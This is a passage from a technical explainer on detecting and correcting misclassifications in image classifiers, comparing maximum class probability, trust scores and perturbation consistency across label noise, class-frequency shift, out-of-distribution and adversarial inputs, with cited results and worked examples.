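Both flags miss a wrong label when the network gives it a high probability and the input lies close to training examples of the predicted class. These conditions often occur together because MCP and the trust score usually depend on the same learned features. The table lists six causes of missed errors.

| Cause | MCP | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error on an ordinary input | Misses it | Usually misses it too |
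| Input far from the training data | Can be close to 1 | Close to 1, so only a threshold above 1 catches it |
| Input whose features resemble a wrong class | Misses it | Misses it |
| Wrong labels in the reference data | Misses errors that the network learned from them | Misses these too, and can fail even if the network did not learn them |
| Changed class frequencies | Misses errors on classes that were rare in training | Probably misses some of them |
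| Adversarial change | Often higher for attacked inputs than for clean ones | Fails if the features move into the wrong class |

### Confident errors on ordinary inputs

A stricter threshold catches more errors, but it also rejects more correct labels for each additional error it catches. The table shows this for the 708 errors of the CIFAR-10 network in *ShiftGuard*. Successive rows show the results of rejecting more of the predictions with the lowest MCP.

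| Share rejected | Errors still accepted | Correct labels lost per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 283 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 98 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 43 | 17 |
| 50% | 8 | 56 |

Dogs labelled "cat" and cats labelled "dog" account for 133 of the 708 errors.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) report that in a typical test of 1,000 images, about 600 predictions had an MCP of at least 0.90, and 15 of these were wrong. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) describes moderately confident errors in a group of mislabelled eye scans, which had an MCP between 0.5 and 0.8 and a true-class probability below about 0.3. An MCP threshold of 0.5 would accept all of them.

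The trust score often repeats the network's mistake because of how training arranges the features. *MahaVar* (2026) describes neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class shrink towards their average, and the final layer's weights line up with these averages. The network then picks the class whose average is nearest. If the weights are a times the class averages, the averages are equally far from the overall centre, and the offsets are equal, then

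logit of the predicted class − logit of class j = (a/2) × [d(j)² − d(predicted)²]

where d is the distance to a class average. The predicted class has the highest logit, so it must also be the nearest. With fully collapsed classes, the trust score can therefore never fall below 1, whatever the true class.

Suppose a is 1 and the features of a fox photograph lie at distance 1 from those of the cats and 3 from those of the foxes. With two classes, the logit gap is 4, the predicted label is "cat", MCP is 0.98 and the trust score is 3. Both scores are high, so neither flag catches the error. Real networks collapse only partly, so the two scores can still disagree somewhat.

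Vision-language models also make confident errors. One such model, CLIP, classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. *ViLU* (2025) measured how well a softmax-based score, similar to MCP, detects CLIP's errors. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time, and the score detected its errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 64.1%. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) found that MCP still often beats more elaborate out-of-distribution scores on vision-language models. It proposes comparing the image with other images of the predicted class as well as with text.

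Some vision-language models state their confidence in words or numbers, which is a different signal from MCP. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, stated its highest confidence on many wrong answers. The model's expected calibration error was 0.38, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for the closed models in the same test.

### Checking whether the label is stable

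If a confident error were fragile, a slight change to the image might expose it. Kalita and Singh tested this in 201 evaluations. They altered each image in six mild ways: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two quantities, the share of changes that leave the label unchanged and one minus the average change in MCP.

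The table gives the AUROC of each score for separating right from wrong labels on unaltered images.

| Networks | Evaluations | MCP | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, only the last layer trained for the task | 48 | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| Vision transformers, only the last layer trained for the task | 36 | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| Collection of 13 designs | 39 | 86.5% | 77.8% |
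| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 85.1% | 78.6% |

Consistency did worse than MCP on average in every group, although it needs seven passes through the network instead of one and took 8 to 15 times as long. Among predictions with an MCP of at least 0.90, the share of changes that preserved the label had an AUROC of 50.8%, barely better than chance at finding the confident errors. The logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, reached 77.3% on the same predictions.

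An inequality explains much of this result. If a change to the image flips the label, then

logit margin ≤ √2 × length of the change in the logits

where the margin is that of the original image. A flip requires the top logit to fall and another to rise until they meet. The shortest way to close the gap is to move each of them by half the margin, which gives a change of length margin/√2.

The cat photograph with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 has a margin of 1.0, so its logits must move by at least 0.71 to flip the label. The logits of a photograph with a margin of 4.0 would have to move by at least 2.83.

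So whether a label flips depends on the margin, which the network's output already contains, and on how far the logits move. Stability can add information only if the logits of wrong predictions move differently from those of right predictions with the same original output. Kalita and Singh grouped predictions with similar margins and used the size of the movement to detect errors within each group. AUROC averaged 51.5%, barely above chance, and exceeded 50% in only 37 of 84 evaluations.

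The same inequality lets a user certify labels as stable without labelled data. The user measures how far the logits move on a separate set of images and certifies new labels whose margin is large enough. With a permitted failure rate of 5%, the method certified labels for 23% of the images, and only 0.02% of all images had a certified label that still flipped. Certified labels were right 98.9% of the time, against 82.6% for the others, but 1.1% of the labels certified as stable were wrong. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) similarly reports that, for text, overconfident wrong answers were not clearly more sensitive to small disturbances than confident right ones.

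On images with four kinds of noise, consistency detected errors better than the margin did, by 5 to 11 percentage points of AUROC. Blurring was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 87.8% against 75.3% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes afterward probably depended on the noise. Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. The combination gained 13 points on noisy images when its training data included labelled images with the same noise, but less than one point when it was trained only on clean images. A user would therefore need to know in advance what kind of noise to expect.

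Averaging predictions works better than measuring their disagreement. On the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 92.0% for MCP.

### Inputs far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs become less like the training data. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built from ReLU layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

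If we multiply an input by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one linear region, because there are finitely many of them. From then on, each logit changes by a fixed amount per unit of α, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens without limit and MCP approaches 1.

Suppose the logits of three classes are 0.5α, 0.2α and −0.1α. MCP is 0.44 when α is 1, 0.95 when α is 10 and 0.998 when α is 20. The input has moved far from anything in the training set, but the network now assigns almost all the probability to one class. The theorem covers almost every starting input, provided that no two classes' logits change identically within a region.

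Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, because with a temperature of 10, α in the example only has to be ten times as large to produce the same MCP. A stricter threshold does not help either, because MCP can get arbitrarily close to 1. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on closeness to stored points. Far from all of them, the logits become nearly equal, so each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

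Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. To test whether the effect still matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. For the CIFAR-10 network, a typical noise image had to be scaled up by a factor of 8.1, and 99.9% of the images still had an MCP above 0.95 afterward.

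MCP does better on ordinary pictures from another dataset. The same network had an average MCP of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on images of house numbers. MCP separated the two sets with an AUROC of 85%. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to be uncertain about noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Its average MCP on house numbers fell to 0.26 without any loss of accuracy, but its average on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training data, stayed at 0.76.

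The trust score behaves differently because it is a ratio. If p and r are the nearest examples of the predicted and rival classes, the two distances can differ by at most the distance between p and r. This difference stays limited while both distances grow, so

|trust score − 1| ≤ distance between p and r / distance to the predicted class

and the score approaches 1. In the earlier example with cats, foxes and dogs on a plane, the label "cat" had a trust score of 0.4 for a photograph at (4, 5). At (400, 500), the distances after filtering are 638.9 to the cats, 631.3 to the foxes and 629.4 to the dogs. The score is now 0.985 for "cat" and 1.003 for "dog".

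A threshold of 1.2 would flag both labels, while a threshold of 0.9 would accept both. An ordinary photograph halfway between two classes also scores near 1, so the ratio cannot distinguish it from this input. The input's distance of more than 600 from every class would clearly separate the two cases. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) cites earlier successes in using trust scores to detect changes in the data. Those successes are compatible with the geometry, since the average of a set of scores mostly well above 1 would fall if many of them moved towards 1.

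### Inputs that resemble a wrong class

Like CANARY, both MCP and a trust score computed in feature space accept a fox labelled "cat" if its features match those of a typical cat. Shin and Kim suggest looking for additional signals outside the features, such as properties of the raw image.

Training that pulls each class's features together may make such overlaps more harmful. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that one such method made out-of-distribution inputs harder to detect. This may be because the method also pulls unfamiliar inputs towards the known classes.

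In vision-language models, the mistake can begin with how the model reads the image. *VL-Calibration* (2026) manually reviewed high-confidence wrong answers. Most involved visual hallucination, in which the model reported details that were absent or misread those that were present. In the others, the model relied on general expectations over evidence in the image. A second score computed from the same faulty reading would probably miss the error too.

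Sometimes the features contain evidence of an error that the confidence score does not use. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) studies a model that estimates camera positions from pairs of photographs. The model is not a classifier, but its confidence raises the same problem. On a deliberately difficult collection, it failed on 12.2% of the pairs in the half where it was more confident. Its confidence detected these failures with an AUROC of 69.9%, while a linear model trained on its internal features, using other pairs with known failures, reached 90.0%. This method requires labelled failures, which were scarce for ConfidNet.

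### Wrong labels in the reference data

The trust score relies on correct training labels. A fox mislabelled "cat" in the training set can hide an error or cause a false alarm, like the stray "cat" point at (4, 4) in the two-dimensional example.

The filter of Jiang and colleagues discarded that cat, but wrong labels can occur in groups. Suppose a second stray photograph labelled "cat" lies at (4, 3.5), and both photographs really show foxes. With k at 2, the filter keeps both, because each lies only 0.5 from its nearest neighbour in the class, closer than the genuine cats are to each other. The wrong label "cat" at (4, 5) again gets a trust score of 2. The alternative filter in the released code compares labels across classes. With three neighbours, it would remove both photographs, because two of the three nearest neighbours of each are labelled "fox".

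MCP does not use the training examples when scoring a new input, so a few wrong labels may hardly affect it. But if one kind of fox is always labelled "cat", the network can learn that rule and apply it with high confidence. Both flags then miss the errors, which would even count as correct on a test set with the same labelling mistake.

Similar scores can help clean the data. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) uses "trust score" more broadly, for any score that ranks labels by their probability given the input. Xiong and colleagues apply NeighborAgg to the human-assigned label instead of the network's prediction. They treat labels that score below a threshold as suspect, and the threshold is set to limit the chance of flagging a correct label. With a limit of 5%, a user with 10,000 correctly labelled examples should expect at most about 500 false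 alarms.

Wrong labels are harder to tell from correct ones when they are more common. *Robust and Efficient Boosting Method using the Conditional Risk* (2018) estimated the probability of each label in artificial data. When 10% of 500 labels were wrong, the average estimate was 0.92 for correct labels and 0.09 for wrong ones. The gap narrowed when more labels were wrong.

### Changed class frequencies

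A network's probabilities reflect how common each class was in training, so if the frequencies change, the network can keep predicting the formerly common classes with high confidence. Kalita and Singh found this in OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans with four classes. Normal scans made up 47% of the training set, and scans with drusen (small deposits under the retina) made up 8%. In the test set, each class made up 25%. A ResNet-18 with a newly trained last layer recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels.

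When the old and new frequencies are known, a simple correction adds the following amount to the logit of each class:

ln(new frequency / old frequency)

The correction adds ln(0.25/0.472) = −0.64 to the "normal" logit and ln(0.25/0.080) = 1.14 to the "drusen" logit. Suppose a scan's "normal" logit is 1.5 above its "drusen" logit and the other classes contribute almost nothing. The network predicts "normal" with an MCP of 0.82. After the correction, "drusen" is ahead by 0.28 and has a probability of 0.57. The correction assumes that only the class frequencies have changed and that scans within each class look the same as before.

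Kalita and Singh measured the problem by subtracting the average consistency score from accuracy. A large negative gap means many labels are stable but wrong. Across 33 evaluations on OCTMNIST, the correction reduced the average gap by about 40%, from −26.4 to −16.2 percentage points, but this does not mean it corrected 40% of the errors. The share of drusen scans the networks recognised rose from 14% to 53%.

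The new frequencies are often unknown. When Kalita and Singh estimated them from the network's outputs on unlabelled test scans, the gap shrank only to −22.4 points. Some of the gap also has another cause, because networks in which only the last layer was new still had a gap of about −10 to −13 points on scans with the training frequencies. Retraining the whole network on retinal scans did not remove the gap on the test set, so a mismatch between everyday photographs and eye scans cannot be the only explanation.

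To test the role of class frequencies directly, they removed 98% of the birds and cats from a CIFAR-10 training set but kept the test set balanced. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, and 82% of its labels for those images stayed the same when the images changed slightly. The gap grew from −6.0 to −17.5 points, and the correction narrowed it to −8.3.

Kalita and Singh did not compute the trust score, but it probably has part of the same problem. A class with more examples is more likely to have one very close to a new input. If two classes are equally spread out around the input, the distance to the nearest example of each is roughly proportional to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples in the class and d is the number of dimensions. OCTMNIST has 5.9 times as many normal scans as drusen scans for training. The nearest drusen scan would be about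 2.4 times as far away as the nearest normal scan in two dimensions, but only 1.09 times as far in 20. The direct effect is therefore small in high-dimensional features, although the features are also learned from the unbalanced training set. If class frequencies change after a threshold is set, that threshold may no longer suit either score.

### Adversarial inputs

Kalita and Singh also tested gradient attacks, which use the network's calculations to find small image changes that cause an error. A budget of 2/255 means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by more than 2. The table shows how well several scores separated clean images from attacked ones on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the class averages, allowing for their normal spread. The score in the last row measures how far the features move under the six mild image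 changes.

| Score | AUROC at 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Consistency | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Movement of the features | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

MCP scores below 50% because it usually ranks attacked images above clean ones. In random pairs of one clean and one attacked image, the clean image had the higher MCP only 37% of the time at the smallest attack budget and almost never at the largest. Reversing the score would turn 37% into 63%, but a user who distrusted high MCPs would also reject the best predictions on ordinary images.

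MCP also failed to separate correct from incorrect predictions in a mixture of clean and attacked images. Its AUROC was 32% at an attack strength of 2/255, compared with 87% for consistency. As with noise, the attack distorts the network's output, and mild changes to the image, such as blur, partly undo the distortion.

The results for Mahalanobis distance suggest that attacked images often have unusual features. The trust score may not detect this, because it is a ratio of distances and discards their overall size. If an attack moves the features close to examples of the wrong class, the trust score is high and both flags miss the error.

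These attacks were also not designed to evade the detector. Detectors that work well against a fixed attack often fail against an attacker who knows how they work. Kalita and Singh confirmed that consistency has this weakness, and they do not claim that it protects a network against attacks.

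## Why does knowing that a label is doubtful not give the right label?

An estimate of how likely a label is to be wrong is enough to flag it, but not to replace it. A replacement has to be more likely to be right than the original label, and for many flagged inputs no other label is.

### The best guess can still be doubtful

Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for fox and 0.25 for dog, and these probabilities are exact. The label "cat" is wrong 60% of the time, so it makes sense to flag it. But it is still the best choice, because "fox" would be wrong 65% of the time and "dog" 75%. Picking labels at random in proportion to their probabilities would be right 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time, slightly less often than always picking "fox".

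If the probabilities are exact, the predicted class is the most probable one at every level of the maximum class probability (MCP), so any substitute is at most as likely to be right. Computing more scores from the same input does not help, because any rule that turns an input into a label is itself a classifier and cannot beat the Bayes-optimal one.

The argument holds as long as the predicted class is the most probable one, even if the network's probabilities are inexact. If the network output 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for the same photograph, it would be badly overconfident, but "cat" would still be the best answer.

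Replacing a label makes a correct prediction more likely only if the original label has less than a 50% chance of being right, because the class probabilities add up to 100%. In the earlier hospital example, it was best to send a scan to a doctor when its MCP was below 0.8. If the probabilities are exact, a scan with an MCP of 0.7 should therefore go to a doctor, but its label still has a 70% chance of being right, and every alternative has at most a 30% chance.

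### What a perfect flag would achieve

Suppose a flag marks every wrong label and no correct one. With two classes, the flag is enough to correct every error, because if the label "benign" is wrong, the mole is malignant. With K classes, K − 1 candidates remain, and a random guess among them is right 1 time in 9 with ten classes and 1 time in 99 with a hundred.

The CIFAR-10 network in *ShiftGuard* made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. If a flag identified exactly those errors, replacing each wrong label with a random guess from the other nine classes would correct about 79 of them and raise accuracy from 92.9% to 93.7%. The CIFAR-100 network of Jiang and colleagues made about 2,950 errors, and the same procedure, with 99 other classes to guess from, would correct about 30.

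The network's other probabilities allow a better guess. Once we know that the photograph does not show a cat, the probability of "fox" rises from 0.35 to 0.35/0.60 = 0.58. Of 1,000 such photographs, the perfect flag would mark the 600 that show no cat. Changing those labels to "fox" would correct 350 of them and raise accuracy from 40% to 75%.

This does not contradict the optimality argument, because such a flag would contain information about the true label that the photograph lacks. If the 1,000 photographs are identical, any score computed from them is too, so a threshold flags all of them or none.

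### The break-even rule

Real flags also mark correct labels. Suppose a user replaces every flagged label with a different one. Each false alarm then turns a right label into a wrong one. A caught error becomes a right label only if the new label is the true one. Otherwise one wrong label takes the place of another, and accuracy stays the same. Therefore

net gain = q × errors caught − false alarms

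where q is the share of caught errors that receive the right new label. The gain is positive only if the flag's precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, exceeds 1/(1 + q).

| Share of caught errors given the right label (q) | Precision needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 1 in 9 (blind guess, ten classes) | 90% |
| 1 in 99 (blind guess, a hundred classes) | 99% |

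Suppose a ten-class classifier makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 inputs, and one threshold flags 1,000 labels, of which 500 are wrong. If the user replaces every flagged label with another class and 60% of the wrong ones are corrected, the user gains 300 right labels and loses 500, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. A stricter threshold flags only 200 labels, of which 150 are wrong. At the same correction rate, the user gains 90 right labels and loses 50, so accuracy rises to 90.4%. If the user chose replacements at random from the other nine classes, the stricter threshold would gain only about 17 right labels and still lose 50.

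Changing every flagged label can lower accuracy even when the flag is good and the new labels are chosen perfectly. When *ShiftGuard* rejected the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest MCP, it caught 425 of the 708 errors, along with 575 correct labels. Replacing all 1,000 labels would fix at most 425 errors and lose 575 correct labels, a net loss of at least 150. An expert reviewing the same images could correct the 425 errors and keep the 575 correct labels.

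### When the softmax output is biased

Relabelling from the softmax output alone can help if the output is systematically wrong. Let p be the network's probability that a mole is malignant, and let c(p) be the actual share of malignant moles among those with output p. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove that, for two classes, no rule using only p does better than recalibrating, or replacing p with c(p), and then deciding. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this rule predicts "malignant" when c(p) is at least 0.5.

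The network itself predicts "malignant" when p is at least 0.5. The two rules therefore disagree only where p and c(p) lie on opposite sides of 0.5, and there recalibration raises accuracy by

2 × |c(p) − 0.5|

Switching a label raises accuracy only when the classifier's bias has made it predict the less common class. Suppose only 45% of the moles with an output of 0.60 for "malignant" are malignant. Switching their labels to "benign" raises accuracy from 45% to 55%. But if 60% of the moles with an output of 0.95 are malignant, switching lowers accuracy from 60% to 40%, even though the output is much further from the actual rate.

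With more classes, switching the label likewise helps only if another class is more common than the predicted one among inputs with the same output. The correction for changed class frequencies relies on such a bias when it relabels retinal scans from "normal" to "drusen".

Recalibration cannot separate inputs that have the same output. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.60 for a group of moles, half of which have a 90% chance of being malignant and half a 30% chance. The average is 60%, so the output is perfectly calibrated, and "malignant" is right 60% of the time. A classifier that could tell the two halves apart would be right 90% of the time on one and 70% on the other, or 80% overall. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of the true probabilities within such a group the grouping loss. They also derive the minimum gain in accuracy that the best possible classifier would achieve for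 a given variance. Here the variance is 0.09, so the gain is at least 10 percentage points. A repair needs information beyond the output to achieve any of this gain.

In a network with many classes, the full set of logits contains more information than the largest probability. For example, the "fox" logit may tend to be higher for dogs than for cats, which would help tell dogs from cats. *Money on the Table* (Delahunt, Mehanian and Kutz, 2019) uses labelled validation images to estimate how each logit typically responds to each class. The method keeps the network's label when MCP is high. When MCP is low, it finds the class whose typical responses best match the image's logits, and adopts that class if matches to it were reliable on the validation images.

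On small networks for the MNIST digits, the method removed 6% to 20% of the errors. These figures are optimistic, because Delahunt and colleagues reported the settings that worked best on the test images. On deeper networks, the method removed 1.0% to 2.6% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.13% on CIFAR-100, or about five of every 4,000 errors. Delahunt and colleagues also tried a similar method, a Naïve Bayes classifier, on all the MNIST digits instead of only the doubtful ones, and it did consistently worse than the softmax.

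### Switching to the rival class

The rival class in the trust score is a candidate replacement for the predicted label. If a user switches to it whenever the score is below 1, the final label is always the nearest class. The procedure then gives exactly the same labels as a nearest-neighbour classifier on the filtered training data (or on all of it, if the user skips the filter), and the network's prediction no longer affects the result.

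A lower threshold of 0.5 gives a hybrid that keeps the network's label unless the rival class is less than half as far away as the predicted class. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the label "cat" for the photograph at (4, 5) had a score of 0.4 after filtering, so the hybrid would change it to "fox".

Trust score thresholds above 1 are unsuitable for switching labels, even where they flag errors well. A label with a score of 1.1 already belongs to the nearest class, so switching would replace it with a class that is farther away and that the network did not predict.

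Theorem 4 of Jiang and colleagues relies on the assumption that a clearly nearer class is also more probable. If that is true, switching to the rival class when the trust score is clearly low raises the chance of a right label, because the rival is more probable than the predicted class. The rival may still not be the most probable class overall. Suppose "clearly nearer" means nearer by more than 20%, and an input labelled "cat" has the following distances and true probabilities.

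| Class | Distance | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Dog | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Cat | 5.0 | 0.15 |

The trust score is 2.0/5.0 = 0.4, and switching from "cat" to "fox" raises the chance of being right from 15% to 40%. Switching to "dog" would raise it to 45%, but foxes are only 9% nearer than dogs, so the assumption does not determine which of these two labels is more probable.

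A network with exact probabilities would have predicted "dog" here, with a trust score of 2.0/2.2 = 0.91, which is not clearly low. The claim that the trust score "cannot repair" predictions therefore depends on whether the network or the nearest-neighbour classifier labels more of the flagged inputs correctly. Switching to the nearest-neighbour label raises accuracy on those inputs if the nearest-neighbour classifier does better, and lowers it if the network does.

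### Which classifier is more accurate?

In *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021) classified ImageNet images using the features of a trained network, and compared a linear layer with a weighted vote among the nearest training examples. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for newer networks that learn their features without labels. One of these, the masked autoencoder (MAE), learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

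| Network | Labels used to learn the features | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 72.65% | 76.01% |
| Swin-T | Yes | 80.06% | 80.98% |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 77.27% | 75.70% |
| ViT-L/16 | Yes | 80.25% | 79.20% |
| ResNet-50 (DINO) | No | 68.40% | 74.38% |
| ViT-L/16 (DINOv3) | No | 82.17% | 83.40% |
| ViT-L/16 (MAE) | No | 31.40% | 60.28% |

On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, replacing every predicted label with the neighbours' label would lose a net 1,680 correct labels for the ResNet-50 trained with labels and gain a net 785 for ViT-B/16. With the MAE features, it would almost halve the accuracy. A linear layer can extract much information about the class from the MAE features, but plain distance weights all features equally, including those that have little to do with the class.

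The two methods were closer on three smaller datasets. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) combined the neighbours found at every layer of a network. Accuracy changed from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset.

Nearest neighbours' labels plausibly differ little from the network's predictions when the neighbours are found in the network's own last layers. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) compared a CIFAR-10 network's softmax output with the share of each label among an image's nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. The two were similar, with a median chi-square distance of 0.14, where 0 means identical. If the neighbours' labels mostly match the network's output, they will also match many of its errors.

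These comparisons are only a rough guide to what the trust score would achieve. They use votes among several neighbours, while the trust score compares single distances. They also cover all images, but a hybrid changes only the labels with low scores. A nearest-neighbour classifier that is less accurate overall could still be more accurate on the low-scoring images, as it was for the lowest-scoring digits in Seldon's example.

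### Switching only the doubtful labels

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, tested a hybrid that keeps the network's label if MCP is above a threshold and otherwise takes the label from a vote among the nearest training examples. The vote may return the original label, so a false alarm does not always replace a correct label with a wrong one. The net gain is the number of flagged inputs that the neighbours label correctly minus the number that the network labels correctly.

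The task was to decide how two sentences relate, such as whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Rajani and colleagues used two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and chose the thresholds on validation data. SNLI is a standard collection of sentence pairs, and its augmented version adds pairs that people edited to change the correct label. People wrote the ANLI pairs to mislead earlier models, and HANS tests whether a model relies on superficial word patterns.

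| Test set | Model | MCP threshold | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 0.74 | 75.7% | 75.8% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 0.55 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| SNLI, augmented | BERT | 0.53 | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| SNLI, augmented | RoBERTa | 0.40 | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| ANLI | BERT | 0.95 | 47.2% | 48.5% |
| ANLI | RoBERTa | 0.96 | 44.4% | 47.9% |
| HANS | BERT | 0.84 | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| HANS | RoBERTa | 0.62 | 59.3% | 59.6% |

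The largest gains were on ANLI, where both models were wrong more often than right. The thresholds there were also very high, so the hybrid took the label from the neighbours for every prediction with an MCP of up to 0.95 or 0.96. On the other test sets, the hybrid gained at most half a percentage point.

The HANS result for BERT illustrates the break-even rule. On pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, the hybrid raised accuracy from 18.2% to 24.6% for one kind of word pattern and from 23.3% to 25.4% for another, but did not change it for the third. Overall accuracy stayed at 52.4%, so the hybrid must have lost about as many right labels on pairs where the first sentence does imply the second.

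Mixing the two sets of probabilities makes a separate flag unnecessary. Jia and colleagues computed

mixed probability = λ × neighbours' probability + (1 − λ) × network's probability

and tuned the weight λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the neighbours give the cat photograph probabilities of 0.20 for cat, 0.60 for fox and 0.20 for dog. Mixing these with the network's 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gives 0.30 for cat and 0.475 for fox, so the label changes. If the network had given "cat" 0.90 and "fox" 0.06, the label would have stayed, with 0.55 against 0.33. A change of label thus requires a doubtful prediction or very strong contrary evidence.

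On ImageNet, the mixture was more accurate than both the linear classifier and the neighbours for every network that Jia and colleagues tested. It beat the linear classifier by 0.37 points on the ResNet-50 trained with labels and by 1.78 points on ViT-B/16, though the neighbours alone achieved most of the gain on ViT-B/16. On some smaller collections of birds, flowers, dogs and cars, mixing improved accuracy on the validation images but not on the test images, probably because the tuning overfitted the validation images.

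### From detecting attacks to correcting them

In theory, a sufficiently reliable detector of adversarial inputs can also be used to recover the right label, as Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The proof relies on the fact that an altered photograph of a fox, for example, is close to the unaltered original, which the network may well label correctly.

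A detector in this sense is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε for a given photograph if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either returns the right label or rejects. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that always answers:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within a distance of ε/2 for another input that it accepts, and return the label of that one.
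3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

This classifier is right for every altered version within ε/2 of the original. For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, the original fox photograph is at 10, and ε is 4. Between 6 and 14, the detector either returns "fox" or rejects. If an attacker moves the photograph to 12 and the detector rejects it, the classifier searches the points from 10 to 14 for one that the detector accepts. There is at least one, because the detector accepts the original at 10. Any accepted point in this range is labelled "fox", because the whole range lies between 6 and 14.

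The attacker can move the photograph only half as far as the detector's guarantee extends. If the attacker moved it to 14, a search within 4 of there would reach 18, where the detector might accept a genuine cat.

Tramèr compares the method to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Suppose a sender transmits "cat" as 000 and "fox" as 111. A receiver who gets 010 knows that something went wrong, and if only one digit changed, the message must have been "cat". If two digits of 000 changed, the receiver might get 011. The receiver can still tell that this is an error, but the nearest valid message is now "fox".

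The method is too slow to repair predictions in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to four steps in either direction, the number of altered versions has more than 2,900 digits. Faster searches exist, but with a deep network they may fail to find an input that the detector accepts. Tramèr leaves open whether an efficient method exists, but considers it implausible that this approach could provide one.

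Sufficiently robust detectors also seem to be rare. Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One implied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later defeated several of them. MCP is much further from being robust enough, since attacked images often have a higher MCP than clean ones.

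The theorem does not cover ordinary misclassifications. It requires the detector to label the unaltered photograph correctly, and rejecting that photograph counts as an error. If the detector rejects an unaltered photograph of a fox because the fox looks like a cat, a search of nearby inputs may find only ones labeled "cat".

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of it, which again requires a slow search. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) used this reduction to show that robust learning can need fewer training examples. Its theoretical construction was also too slow to run, but it led to a practical algorithm.

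Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove that for classification, detecting attacks and mitigating them are equivalent, without any slow search. Their definition of mitigation allows a system to flag an input instead of labelling it correctly, so a detector qualifies if it returns the network's original label together with its flag. The proof therefore does not produce a better label, and it is not an efficient version of Tramèr's result.

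Their proof in the other direction, from correction to detection, is more informative. If a method finds the right label by some other route, a user can detect errors by flagging every input for which that label differs from the network's. Any method that reliably corrects labels therefore also provides a flag, with only the small extra computation of comparing two labels.

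## What extra information turns a flag into a correction?

Correcting a flagged prediction requires evidence beyond the network's final output. Researchers have built correction methods that draw this evidence from each of four sources: the network's hidden layers, comparisons with training images, knowledge of how inputs have changed, and labelled failures. On ordinary images, the best method raises a weak classifier's accuracy by up to 23 percentage points, but most methods add less than one point, and some lower accuracy.

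### Votes from the hidden layers

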